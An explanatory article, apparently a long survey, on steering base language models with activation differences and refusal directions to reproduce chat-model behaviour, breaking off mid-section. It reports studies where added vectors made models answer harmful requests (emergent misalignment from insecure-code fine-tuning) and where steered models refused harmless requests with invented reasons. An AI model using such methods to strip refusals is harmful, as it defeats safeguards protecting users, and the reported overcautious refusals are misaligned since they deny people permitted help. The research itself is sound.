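# Reproducing chat model behavior by steering base models with activation differences

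## Base models, chat models and steering vectors

Developers usually build a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. In the second, post-training, developers train the same network further until it behaves like an assistant, answering questions, following instructions, refusing some requests and stopping when it has finished. The result is a chat model, which many papers call an "instruct model".

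Some researchers have tried to get a base model to behave like an assistant without the second stage of training, to find out how much of what that behavior requires is already in the base model. They leave the weights unchanged, add one or a few fixed vectors to the numbers passing through the network as it runs, and measure how much of the assistant's behavior appears. A vector of a few thousand numbers is too small to hold all the recipes a chat model can give. So if adding one makes a base model answer like a chat model, most of what produces those answers was presumably in the base model already.

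### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, but accurate prediction takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A network needs some version of long multiplication to continue this document correctly, and it needs some model of the characters' desires to continue a novel.

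However, nothing in this training marks a question as a request. On the web, a question may come before an answer or another question. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may treat as a pattern and continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old. It might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page. Base models also repeat the instruction, or answer it properly and then write the user's next message and a reply to it.

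Hewitt and colleagues had a judge model compare answers from the base model Llama-2-7B with answers from an instruction-tuned version of it. The base model won only 2.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

Prompting can make a base model behave somewhat more like a chat model. If the input looks like a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant, a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention an early setup that put fourteen example conversations before the real one. A good prompt is therefore the natural baseline for any steering vector. Post-training instead changes the weights, so that a helpful reply is likely without the examples. For InstructGPT, the chat version of GPT-3 described in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people wrote example answers for the network to imitate (supervised fine-tuning).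 They then ranked its outputs, and a second model trained on those rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The residual stream and the chat template

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In steering, an activation is the value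 of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will receive it as part of their input. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Attention, a part of each layer, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector added at one token can affect text written well after it.

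A chat template wraps the conversation in fixed markers before the model processes it. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a special end-of-turn token closes the reply (in simple formats it is the same token that ends a document). When the model produces that token, the software stops generating. A base model has had little or no training in ending turns this way, and stopping is one of the harder behaviors to reproduce. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a steered base model that could hold a conversation. Its main remaining fault was that it failed to end its turns, especially in long or repetitive exchanges.

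The template also complicates experimental design. Researchers have to decide whether to give the base model the chat model's markers, which it may never have seen, or plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Templates also differ in length between models, which can change the best token position for reading activations, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). The wording of the markers may matter less than expected, since Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the role names in their training format with the letters A and B.

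### Adding a vector

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is a fixed vector as long as the residual stream is wide, and α is a number that sets the strength. The weights do not change. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced the version that computes v by simple subtraction, for example the activations on the prompt "Love" minus those on "Hate". Others had already found steering vectors for language models by gradient descent, and researchers working on images had used the same arithmetic to put smiles on faces.

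A positive α pushes the model towards whatever v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small chat models, covering 150 target concepts such as "response contains emojis". As α rose, fewer responses ignored the concept, but more failed to answer the prompt coherently. Success peaked at intermediate values of α, and the position and width of the peak varied a great deal between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Overall success rates ranged from about 11% to 23%, depending on the model and how the researchers had obtained v. On two of the models, one kind of vector needed an α roughly twenty times larger than the other kind for a similar effect, so the α reported in one experiment means very little in another.

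The layer at which a steering vector is added determines how many later layers process it. Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL at each layer in turn. The vector had some effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Its effect weakened at later layers. No theory predicts the best layer in a new model, so experimenters generally try several on held-out prompts and keep the one that works best.

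Steering methods also differ in which tokens they add vectors to. Turner and colleagues added theirs at a subset of the tokens. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, added theirs at every token, reasoning that models drift away from an instruction the longer they write.

For instructions about output format, Stolfo and colleagues kept the direction of v constant but recomputed its strength at each token, to bring the activation's component along v up to its average on prompts that contain the instruction. This is a weaker test of whether one constant shift is enough. Whether the shift is constant also depends on where it is added. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) adds its vector at the output of each block (one layer of the stack), where nothing else in that block acts on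 it, so every input gets the same addition. Changing a bias term inside the attention computation instead would have produced a shift that varied with the input. Even a constant addition has varying effects further on, because the later layers are nonlinear and combine it with whatever the prompt has put in the stream, so one vector could in principle produce many different answers.

### Where the vector comes from

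*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers either derive a steering vector from differences between activations or learn it by gradient descent. When deriving one from base and chat models, they can subtract activations across models or across inputs, and the resulting vectors support different conclusions.

**A base-to-chat difference** comes from running both models on the same text and subtracting the base model's activation from the chat model's, at the same layer and position. Averaged over N texts, this gives

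v = (1/N) Σ (h_chat(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ))

In their 2023 classification of steering methods, Turner and colleagues listed methods that edit weights using the differences left by fine-tuning, but none that did the same with activations. Such methods now exist. For example, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tunes a model, averages the activation differences between the two models on identical prompts, and adds the scaled result to the original model.

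The average keeps only the part of the change that every input shares. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a part. It argues that when all the fine-tuning samples have something in common, a network can lower its training loss by encoding that common element all the time. If adding v to a base model restores a behavior, then a constant vector can replace what post-training did up to that layer, at least for that behavior. The base model's later layers, which had no post-training, must also be able to turn that vector into the behavior.

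A **contrast direction** is computed from one model's activations on two sets of inputs. Stolfo and colleagues paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON, then averaged the differences in activation at the last token. An experimenter can compute such a direction in the chat model and add it to the base model. If this works, the direction has much the same meaning in both models, and post-training has left that part of the representation roughly unchanged. If a direction computed in the base model also works, the evidence is stronger still, because nothing came from the chat model.

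The subtraction also cancels whatever the two sets of inputs have in common, including any trait the chat model shows on all of them, such as answering as an assistant. A contrast direction can therefore restore one behavior without revealing much about the rest of post-training. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because the base model may represent the same thing along a different direction.

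**A trained vector** comes from gradient descent on example text, with the base model frozen. *Post-training is not necessary* trained one vector for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base on ordinary conversations, about 92,000 numbers in total, or one for roughly every 40,000 of the model's weights. Success shows that a constant shift can produce the behavior, but not that post-training makes a similar shift, because gradient descent can settle on any vector that lowers the loss. The vector can also learn something from the example text. Failure is stronger evidence against such a shift than it is with an extracted vector, because the search could have found any constant vector. This holds only if the search went well, and two of the eleven training runs on Qwen produced gibberish.

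### Gap recovered

To compare experiments it helps to put the scores on one scale:

gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (chat score − base score)

On a hypothetical test where the base model scores 20, the chat model 80 and the steered base model 65, steering gains 45 of the 60 points between the base and chat models, so the gap recovered is 75%. The figure is negative if steering lowers the base model's score, and it exceeds 100% if the steered model outscores the chat model.

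The ratio becomes unstable when the base and chat models score nearly the same. Suppose the base model scores 70, the chat model 74 and the steered model 73, so that steering again recovers 75% of the gap. On a test of a few hundred questions, the steered score can easily be off by two points in either direction. That error moves the ratio between about 72% and 78% in the first example, but between 25% and 125% here. Errors in the other two scores make this worse because they change the denominator, and the ratio is undefined when the gap is zero. The problem usually affects base models that already do well on a test, and for them the raw scores are more useful than the ratio.

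The ratio also doesn't capture anything the test leaves out. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying internal features linked to refusal made a model more resistant to attempts to trick it, but lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks, even for safe inputs. With the Qwen vectors at about three times their trained strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish but still produced correct end-of-turn tokens, so a test that counted only those tokens would have recorded a success.

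Averages also hide failures. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors that help on average often have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Stolfo and colleagues partly guarded against this with a separate quality score. GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would contain, then checked the steered answers against them.

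### How much was already there

In its 2022 post on InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that the procedure could not have taught the model much that was new, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. This evidence is indirect and concerns one model family.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea more directly by measuring how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time as a base model and 77.4% of the time after instruction tuning. The base model could match responses to instructions, but it gave all such responses too little probability to produce them.

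They then combined the base model with three handwritten rules, which slowly raised the probability of stopping, penalized repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The win rate against the instruction-tuned model rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. If the tuned model's score against itself is taken as 50%, the rules closed about 46% of the gap, though none of them involves understanding an instruction. This supports the view that the base model already had the ability, but it also means that a steering vector could score fairly well by doing little more than making a few tokens less likely and stopping more likely.

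Marks and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model when fitted to the pretrained one. The features seem to keep their meaning through post-training, as steering between the two models requires.

None of this shows how the behavior got into the base model. Developers increasingly mix instructions and responses into pretraining data, as Hewitt and colleagues warn, and web text now contains a good deal of chatbot output. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data, and got similar results. Most base models lack that assurance, so a vector that makes them act like an assistant may be eliciting behavior the developers trained in on purpose.

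## Computing the average base-to-chat difference and adding it

The simplest way to test whether post-training is a constant shift is to measure the average base-to-chat difference and add it to the base model's activations. The two models' activations can be meaningfully subtracted because the chat model began as a copy of the base model, and each entry of the residual stream usually still has much the same role in both. Two models trained separately would not have this correspondence. Averaging the chat-minus-base differences over positions and texts gives one vector m_ℓ for each layer ℓ. While the base model runs on new prompts, an experimenter adds m_ℓ, scaled by a factor α, to its activations at layer ℓ.

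The natural strength is α = 1, which makes the base model's mean activation at that layer equal to the chat model's on the texts used to compute the average. If steering has no effect until α is much larger, m_ℓ may still point in a useful direction, but the experiment no longer imitates what post-training did.

Even at α = 1, adding the difference matches only the average activations of the two models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) note in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that a constant shift changes the mean of the activations but not their spread. They found that toxic and non-toxic sentences produce activations with different spreads in Gemma-2-2B. A constant shift from one set to the other therefore overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others, and it can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

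### Choosing the text and the tokens

The average difference depends a lot on the text used to compute it. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, layers at the same depth behaved similarly in the two models at every depth. On prompts from an instruction-following test, the similarity was much lower in the later layers. An average over web text therefore probably misses much of what post-training changed, although any differences it does capture are present even when the text doesn't ask the model for anything.

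An average over chats should capture more, but the two models may differ a lot at the chat template's markers simply because only the chat model has learned what they mean. Experimenters can leave those tokens out of the average.

Researchers also have to choose between prompt tokens and response tokens. At the end of the prompt, the base model might still continue with another question, while the chat model is about to answer. Halfway through a good answer, the base model has the earlier part of the answer as evidence of what kind of document this is, so the two models may differ less. Some evidence suggests that the prompt also matters more when adding a change. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* fine-tunes models with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights. The models kept 83% of the gain from fine-tuning when these matrices were active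 only on the input tokens, and 12% when they were active only on the answer tokens. But these tasks had labeled answers, and a model writing several paragraphs may need the change applied for longer.

A smaller choice is how to weight the texts. If every token counts equally, long texts dominate the average. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* avoids this by averaging within each prompt and then across prompts.

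### Adding the mean at every layer

Adding the mean base-to-chat difference at every layer counts the same shift many times, though it might seem the most faithful imitation of post-training, which changes the whole network. Steering at every layer is common enough that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) writes the two most popular steering methods in that form.

Adding the measured differences at multiple layers counts some changes more than once, because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose post-training makes layer 1 add an extra u to the stream and layer 2 an extra w. The measured difference is u after layer 1 and u + w after layer 2, because u is still in the stream. Adding both differences to the base model therefore adds 2u + w in total, but the chat model has only u + w.

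More generally, let u_k be the average extra contribution of layer k, and suppose that the token embeddings are the same in both models. Then

m_ℓ = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

and adding the full mean at all L layers puts in

m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L = L·u₁ + (L − 1)·u₂ + … + u_L

So the first layer's shift is added L times and the last layer's is added once. If every layer contributed equally, a 32-layer model would receive 16.5 times the shift that post-training produced.

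Adding only the increment at each layer, m_ℓ − m_{ℓ−1}, makes the added vectors sum to the correct total, but it still overcounts because the base model's layers also respond to those vectors. Part of layer 2's extra contribution comes from changes to its weights, and the rest is how the original layer 2 would have responded to u. Once the experimenter adds u, the base model produces that second part by itself.

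Rodríguez and colleagues deal with this by working through the layers in order. They estimate the change for the first layer, rerun the model with that change in place, estimate what the second layer still needs, and so on. This steered more effectively than estimating all the layers at once, though they were steering one model from one kind of text towards another, not comparing two models. Adding the mean difference at a single layer avoids the problem.

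The formula above ignores how later layers respond to an early shift, which they may transform into something quite different. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning and found that the shift an early vector caused in later layers was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers. Trained vectors at different layers can therefore have different effects. Mean differences can't be separated in this way, because each one by definition includes whatever earlier layers contributed.

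### What a constant vector leaves out

Suppose now that the experimenter has picked one layer and measured the mean correctly. How much of post-training's effect at that layer can the mean represent? *On Potentiality and Actuality* splits the change for each input x into two parts:

h_chat(x) − h_base(x) = m + r(x)

Here m is the shared component, the mean over all inputs, and r(x) is the input-specific component, whatever is left for that input. The energy of a change is its average squared length, and the energies of the two parts add up:

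E‖h_chat(x) − h_base(x)‖² = ‖m‖² + E‖r(x)‖²

The cross term from expanding the square, 2⟨m, E r(x)⟩, is zero because r(x) averages to zero. The shared component's fraction of the total energy therefore measures how nearly constant the change is. At 100%, post-training shifts the activations by the same vector on every input, and at 0% the shifts average to zero.

Suppose, for example, that post-training shifts two harmful requests by 4 along a "refuse" direction and leaves eight harmless requests where they were. The mean shift is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8. The total energy, measured as the mean squared shift, is (16 + 16)/10 = 3.2, and the shared component accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of it, or 20%. Adding the mean to the base model gives the harmful requests a fifth of the shift they need and also shifts the harmless ones, which should not move. Setting α to 5 gives the harmful requests the full shift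 but increases the unwanted shift in the harmless ones from 0.8 to 4.

If post-training moves a fraction p of the inputs by the same vector and leaves the rest unchanged, the shared component's fraction of the energy equals p. Here it is 20% because post-training moved 20% of the inputs. The figure therefore depends on the choice of text as much as on the models. Averaging over only harmful requests would give a mean of 4 and a share of 100%, but adding that mean would still shift harmless requests by 4. For fine-tuning on a single task, where all the inputs are of one kind, *On Potentiality and Actuality* measured a share of about 83%. Ordinary chats are far more varied, and some features specific to chat models are active only on certain inputs.

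A good reply to this is that adding the same vector to every input can affect the outputs differently. Suppose a unit in a later layer triggers a refusal when its input exceeds 5, and the base model already supplies 4.5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. If the vector adds 0.8 in both cases, the totals become 5.3 and 1.8, so the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the rest. The vector carries no information about which requests are harmful. The base model already distinguished them, but the unit's input on harmful requests was just below the threshold. *On Potentiality and Actuality* argues that when the only addition is a constant, the frozen model must compute every difference between its answers to two inputs.

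The reply depends on the base model already separating the inputs in the right way and on enough layers remaining to use that separation. After the last layer, the only steps left are normalization and multiplication by a fixed matrix that converts the activation into token scores. A constant vector added there raises and lowers mostly the same tokens on every input, so its effect is very similar to that of the handwritten token adjustments that Hewitt and colleagues used.

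Experimenters can at least check beforehand how well the individual differences agree. Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that they worked more reliably when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions. Those were contrast directions, but the averaging is the same. Agreement in direction doesn't ensure that the mean is the right size, though. In the example with ten requests, both nonzero changes point exactly along the mean, but the mean is the wrong size for all ten.

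### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on mean activation differences between two models comes from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples concern one topic or trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 such models, fine-tuned from seven existing models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had been trained on risky financial advice, had learned to prefer cats, or had learned to hide a secret word in a game.

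The researchers ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the activation differences at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the averages revealed the fine-tuning topic. When the researchers converted them into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, taking the best position for each model. Steering the models by adding the differences to their activations also revealed the topic. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad topic for 30 of the 33 models (91%). An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

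The vectors also affect how the models predict text. In three small models that had learned false facts, the researchers replaced the part of each activation along the mean difference with its value from before fine-tuning. The models became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers interpret the constant shift as overfitting to uniform data. Mixing in one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples made the traces much weaker.

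Chat post-training uses varied data, so on this account it should leave little trace. In an appendix to the study, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B in the same way and found no clear difference from their baselines, except at one token position in Qwen3-1.7B. There, the grader marked seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", as relevant to chat. The researchers used a public chat dataset in place of the developers' post-training data, which they did not have.

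This result is only weak evidence against the idea that a constant shift explains chat behavior. The averages came from web text, on which base and chat models differ least. More importantly, the study adds its vectors to the fine-tuned model, not to the model before fine-tuning. That works for finding hidden topics, because exaggerating the change makes it easier to see. In the chat comparison, however, the steered model already answers like an assistant, so its output had little room to become more like chat data. The result doesn't show what the same vector would do to a base model.

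The study gives a reason not to generalize from narrow fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts, the researchers also compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all of chat post-training too. The agent identified the topic about as well as before, so the brief narrow training was easier to read from the average difference than all of the chat post-training.

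### Adding the difference to the earlier model

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* adds the vector to the model from before fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can become harmful in unrelated areas. The researchers fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original versions over the 6,000 coding requests, without the responses. They then added three times this average to the original model at two to four neighboring layers, around or slightly before the middle of the network, while the model processed the prompt and generated its first three tokens.

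All six original models, which the study calls "base" models, had already been through chat post-training. The experiment therefore tests the procedure with a chat model in place of the base model and a fine-tuned version of it in place of the chat model. The score is the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received an answer GPT-4o-mini judged both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original plus vector | Gap recovered |
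|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 158% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 149% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 118% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 278% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | no gap to recover |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | no gap to recover |

The vector's effect extends well beyond the coding requests it came from, but it does not reproduce the fine-tuned model. In all six cases the steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one, even in Gemma and Llama, where fine-tuning had slightly lowered the score. The answers also differed in kind. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often put unrequested programming material into its harmful answers (40 on a 100-point scale), and the steered model did so much less (11). The steered model also answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused.

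Some of the overshoot comes from the amount added. Adding three times the mean difference at each of four neighboring layers comes to roughly twelve times the measured shift, if the mean changes little between layers and the layers in between don't alter what was added. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers varied the strength while adding the vectors at the first 16 layers. Only α = 1 adds the mean difference at its measured size, and it had almost no effect, even though 16 layers' worth had accumulated in the residual stream. One of the 313 answers was both harmful and coherent, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The figure rose to 8.6% at α = 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3. At α = 5, only four answers were coherent.

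Repeated counting also makes the comparison between layers hard to interpret. Adding the vectors at layers 22 to 25 produced harmful answers to 33.6% of requests, and adding them only at layers 24 and 25 produced 0.3%. The researchers conclude that later layers don't work, but the second setting also halves the number of additions. In the strength test, reducing the strength from 2.5 to 2 was enough to remove three quarters of the effect. The scores are noisy too, since what looks like the same configuration at layers 22 to 25 scored 23.3% in the main comparison.

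The study cites earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal, so it needed a control to test whether almost any large vector would have broken the models' refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and built a vector in the same way. At the same strength and layers, this vector produced no harmful answers, and all 313 responses were coherent. This makes it unlikely that just any vector of this type would break refusals. However, the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the difference in results could be because the secure-code vector was shorter.

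The procedure failed most clearly on the control, the model fine-tuned on secure code. That model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests and to 15.0% of a second set of 300, but adding its mean difference recovered 0% of the gap on both sets. Either the change that caused those answers was mostly input-specific, or the coding prompts were the wrong text for measuring it.

### The missing test on base models

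No published study appears to have added the plain average base-to-chat activation difference to a base model and then measured either instruction following or refusal. The experiment would be easy to run, since it requires no training and developers have released both versions of many models. A few studies have run similar experiments.

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a true base model, Llama-2-7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. They averaged the difference between the base and trained models' final-layer activations over a set of prompts. The individual differences were almost parallel to this average, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.9. They conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe", by moving all its activations in one direction.

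That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the shifts could vary a lot in size between prompts. The steering experiments are also hard to interpret, because *D-STEER* uses two different vectors without distinguishing them: the mean difference, and the difference between the output embeddings of a preferred and a dispreferred token. The description of the base-model experiment specifies the second. Adding it improved a judge model's ratings and reduced toxicity up to a moderate strength, beyond which the responses drifted away from the prompt. In the reverse experiment, subtracting an averaged vector from the DPO model brought its behavior almost back to the base model's. The experiments measured toxicity, judged quality, agreement with the preference data and overlap with reference answers, but none of these directly tests whether the model follows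 instructions or refuses harmful requests.

The theory behind *D-STEER* has a similar gap. For any two candidate tokens, the difference in their log-probabilities is the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their output embeddings. Training to prefer one token over the other therefore pushes the activation along that embedding difference, whatever the prompt. But the preferred and dispreferred tokens vary between examples, so the direction does too. *MetaSteer* (2026), a follow-up, states the result only for a fixed pair of tokens and treats the constant shift as a local approximation. Its method lets the change depend on the context.

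*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does measure refusal. The researchers added a direction associated with their safety training to models without that training. They counted refusals on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, and on benign prompts. If the worked example above is right, adding a constant direction should do damage on the benign prompts. The amount of false refusal varied between models, and the researchers call the results "partial replications". One model, GPT-OSS, refused 53% of the jailbreak prompts, but its outputs failed inspection in the other two tests. These reasoning models had already been post-trained, so the experiment tested adding refusal to models that already had some, which is probably easier than producing it in a base model.

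If someone ran the missing test, the mean would probably do better on instruction following than on refusal. A chat model answers a question instead of continuing it with another on nearly every input, so the mean could contain most of that change. Refusal is rare in ordinary chats, so it contributes little to the mean. To get a vector for refusal, it makes more sense to compare activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones.

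## Making base models refuse with a direction from the chat model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found a "refusal direction" that made the model refuse harmless requests when added to the activations. Other researchers have since added refusal directions to base models. The base models then refuse about as many harmful requests as chat models do, but they also start refusing harmless ones.

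### Computing the refusal direction

At each of the chat template's tokens between the request and the reply, and at every layer, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate direction. They tried the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least.

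To induce refusal, they added r at every token, at the layer r was taken from. The length of r is a natural strength to use, because r runs from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, and adding it once moves the average activation for harmless requests to where the average for harmful ones was. The chat models then refused harmless requests and made up reasons for doing so. Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga because such information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and it called a list of present continuous verbs "illegal and unethical".

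*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that steering at the natural strength made Qwen and Llama chat models refuse benign prompts but had no effect on the Mistral and Gemma models in that study.

The two sets of prompts differ in what the user asks for, so r may represent both that the request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse. These nearly always occur together in a chat model, but they could occur separately in a base model, because a model trained on a lot of crime fiction can recognize a request for help with a poisoning without being at all inclined to refuse it.

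In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether base models have the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the base and chat versions of four models, then measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that post-training repurposes it for refusal. This is good evidence that base models separate harmful from harmless requests along the same direction, but since they didn't steer the base models, it isn't evidence that the direction makes a base model refuse.

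### Steering base models to refuse

The same appendix assumes that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but an experiment published later in 2024 found that they often do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that post-training amplifies refusal mechanisms that base models already have.

The experiment used three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. The researchers used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction in each chat model and another in each base model. They added each direction to the base model's activations at every token, at the layer the direction came from, and tuned the strength.

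They had to choose a prompt format for each model. The Qwen base model worked with the unmodified chat template. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they renamed the model's role "assistant" and put colons after the role names. For LLaMA, they used plain role labels and dropped Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have caused refusals by itself.

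The harmful requests were 100 instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average across the three pairs, the unsteered base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

With a refusal direction added, the base models refused over 88% of the harmful requests, which recovers at least (88 − 48)/(90 − 48), or 95%, of the gap. Directions from the base models worked as well as those from the chat models, though the wording of the responses usually differed slightly. The success of the base models' own directions is stronger evidence that these models could already refuse than the success of the chat models' directions.

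The scoring is crude because it misses refusals in unusual words, which base models probably write more often, and it counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then complies. The researchers also warn that small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's answers, so the exact refusal rates matter less than the finding that base models refuse so often.

### Why this is not full recovery

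The 95% figure covers only harmful requests. The steered base models also refused harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

A simple measure of how well a model discriminates is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. This is 90 − 3 = 87 points for the chat models and 48 − 3 = 45 points for the unsteered base models. If steering raises the base models' refusals of harmful requests to 88%, they discriminate worse than before if they also refuse more than 43% of harmless requests. Adding the vector makes the base models refuse as the chat model does, but it doesn't reproduce the chat model's judgment about when to refuse, as in the earlier example where post-training shifted only two requests out of ten.

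Adding the direction at a lower strength could in principle work better, if it pushed only the harmful requests over a threshold for refusal, as in the earlier example of a unit in a later layer. Testing this would require trying a range of strengths on both harmful and harmless requests.

Joad and colleagues did this in two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As they increased the strength, refusals of harmful and benign prompts generally rose together until both were close to 100%. But they had deliberately picked difficult prompts. Without steering, the models wrongly answered half of the harmful ones and wrongly refused half of the benign ones. With plainly harmless requests, there might be a larger gap between the strength at which a base model refuses harmful requests and the strength at which it refuses harmless ones.

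### LLaMA 1 and incompetent refusals

The results for LLaMA 1 7B were messier than those for the other two base models. Without steering, it refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralizing explanations. The refusals of the Qwen and Gemma base models were often surprisingly similar to those of their chat versions.

Steering also made LLaMA refuse more often, whichever model the direction came from. However, LLaMA's own direction often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model replies that it doesn't understand the request or isn't able to help, while Vicuna's direction did this less. So the two directions do not have quite the same meaning. Tests of suppressing refusal also suggested that base and chat versions share a mechanism in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in LLaMA and Vicuna.

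One explanation is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model. It sometimes repeated the instruction, and "I don't know how" may be a reasonable prediction for a model that handles requests badly. Another is that its pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and so contained no ChatGPT refusals to imitate. The experiment included only one such model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

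### What the base models had read

Critics of the experiment objected that the developers' choices of pretraining data might explain why both of the newer base models refuse.

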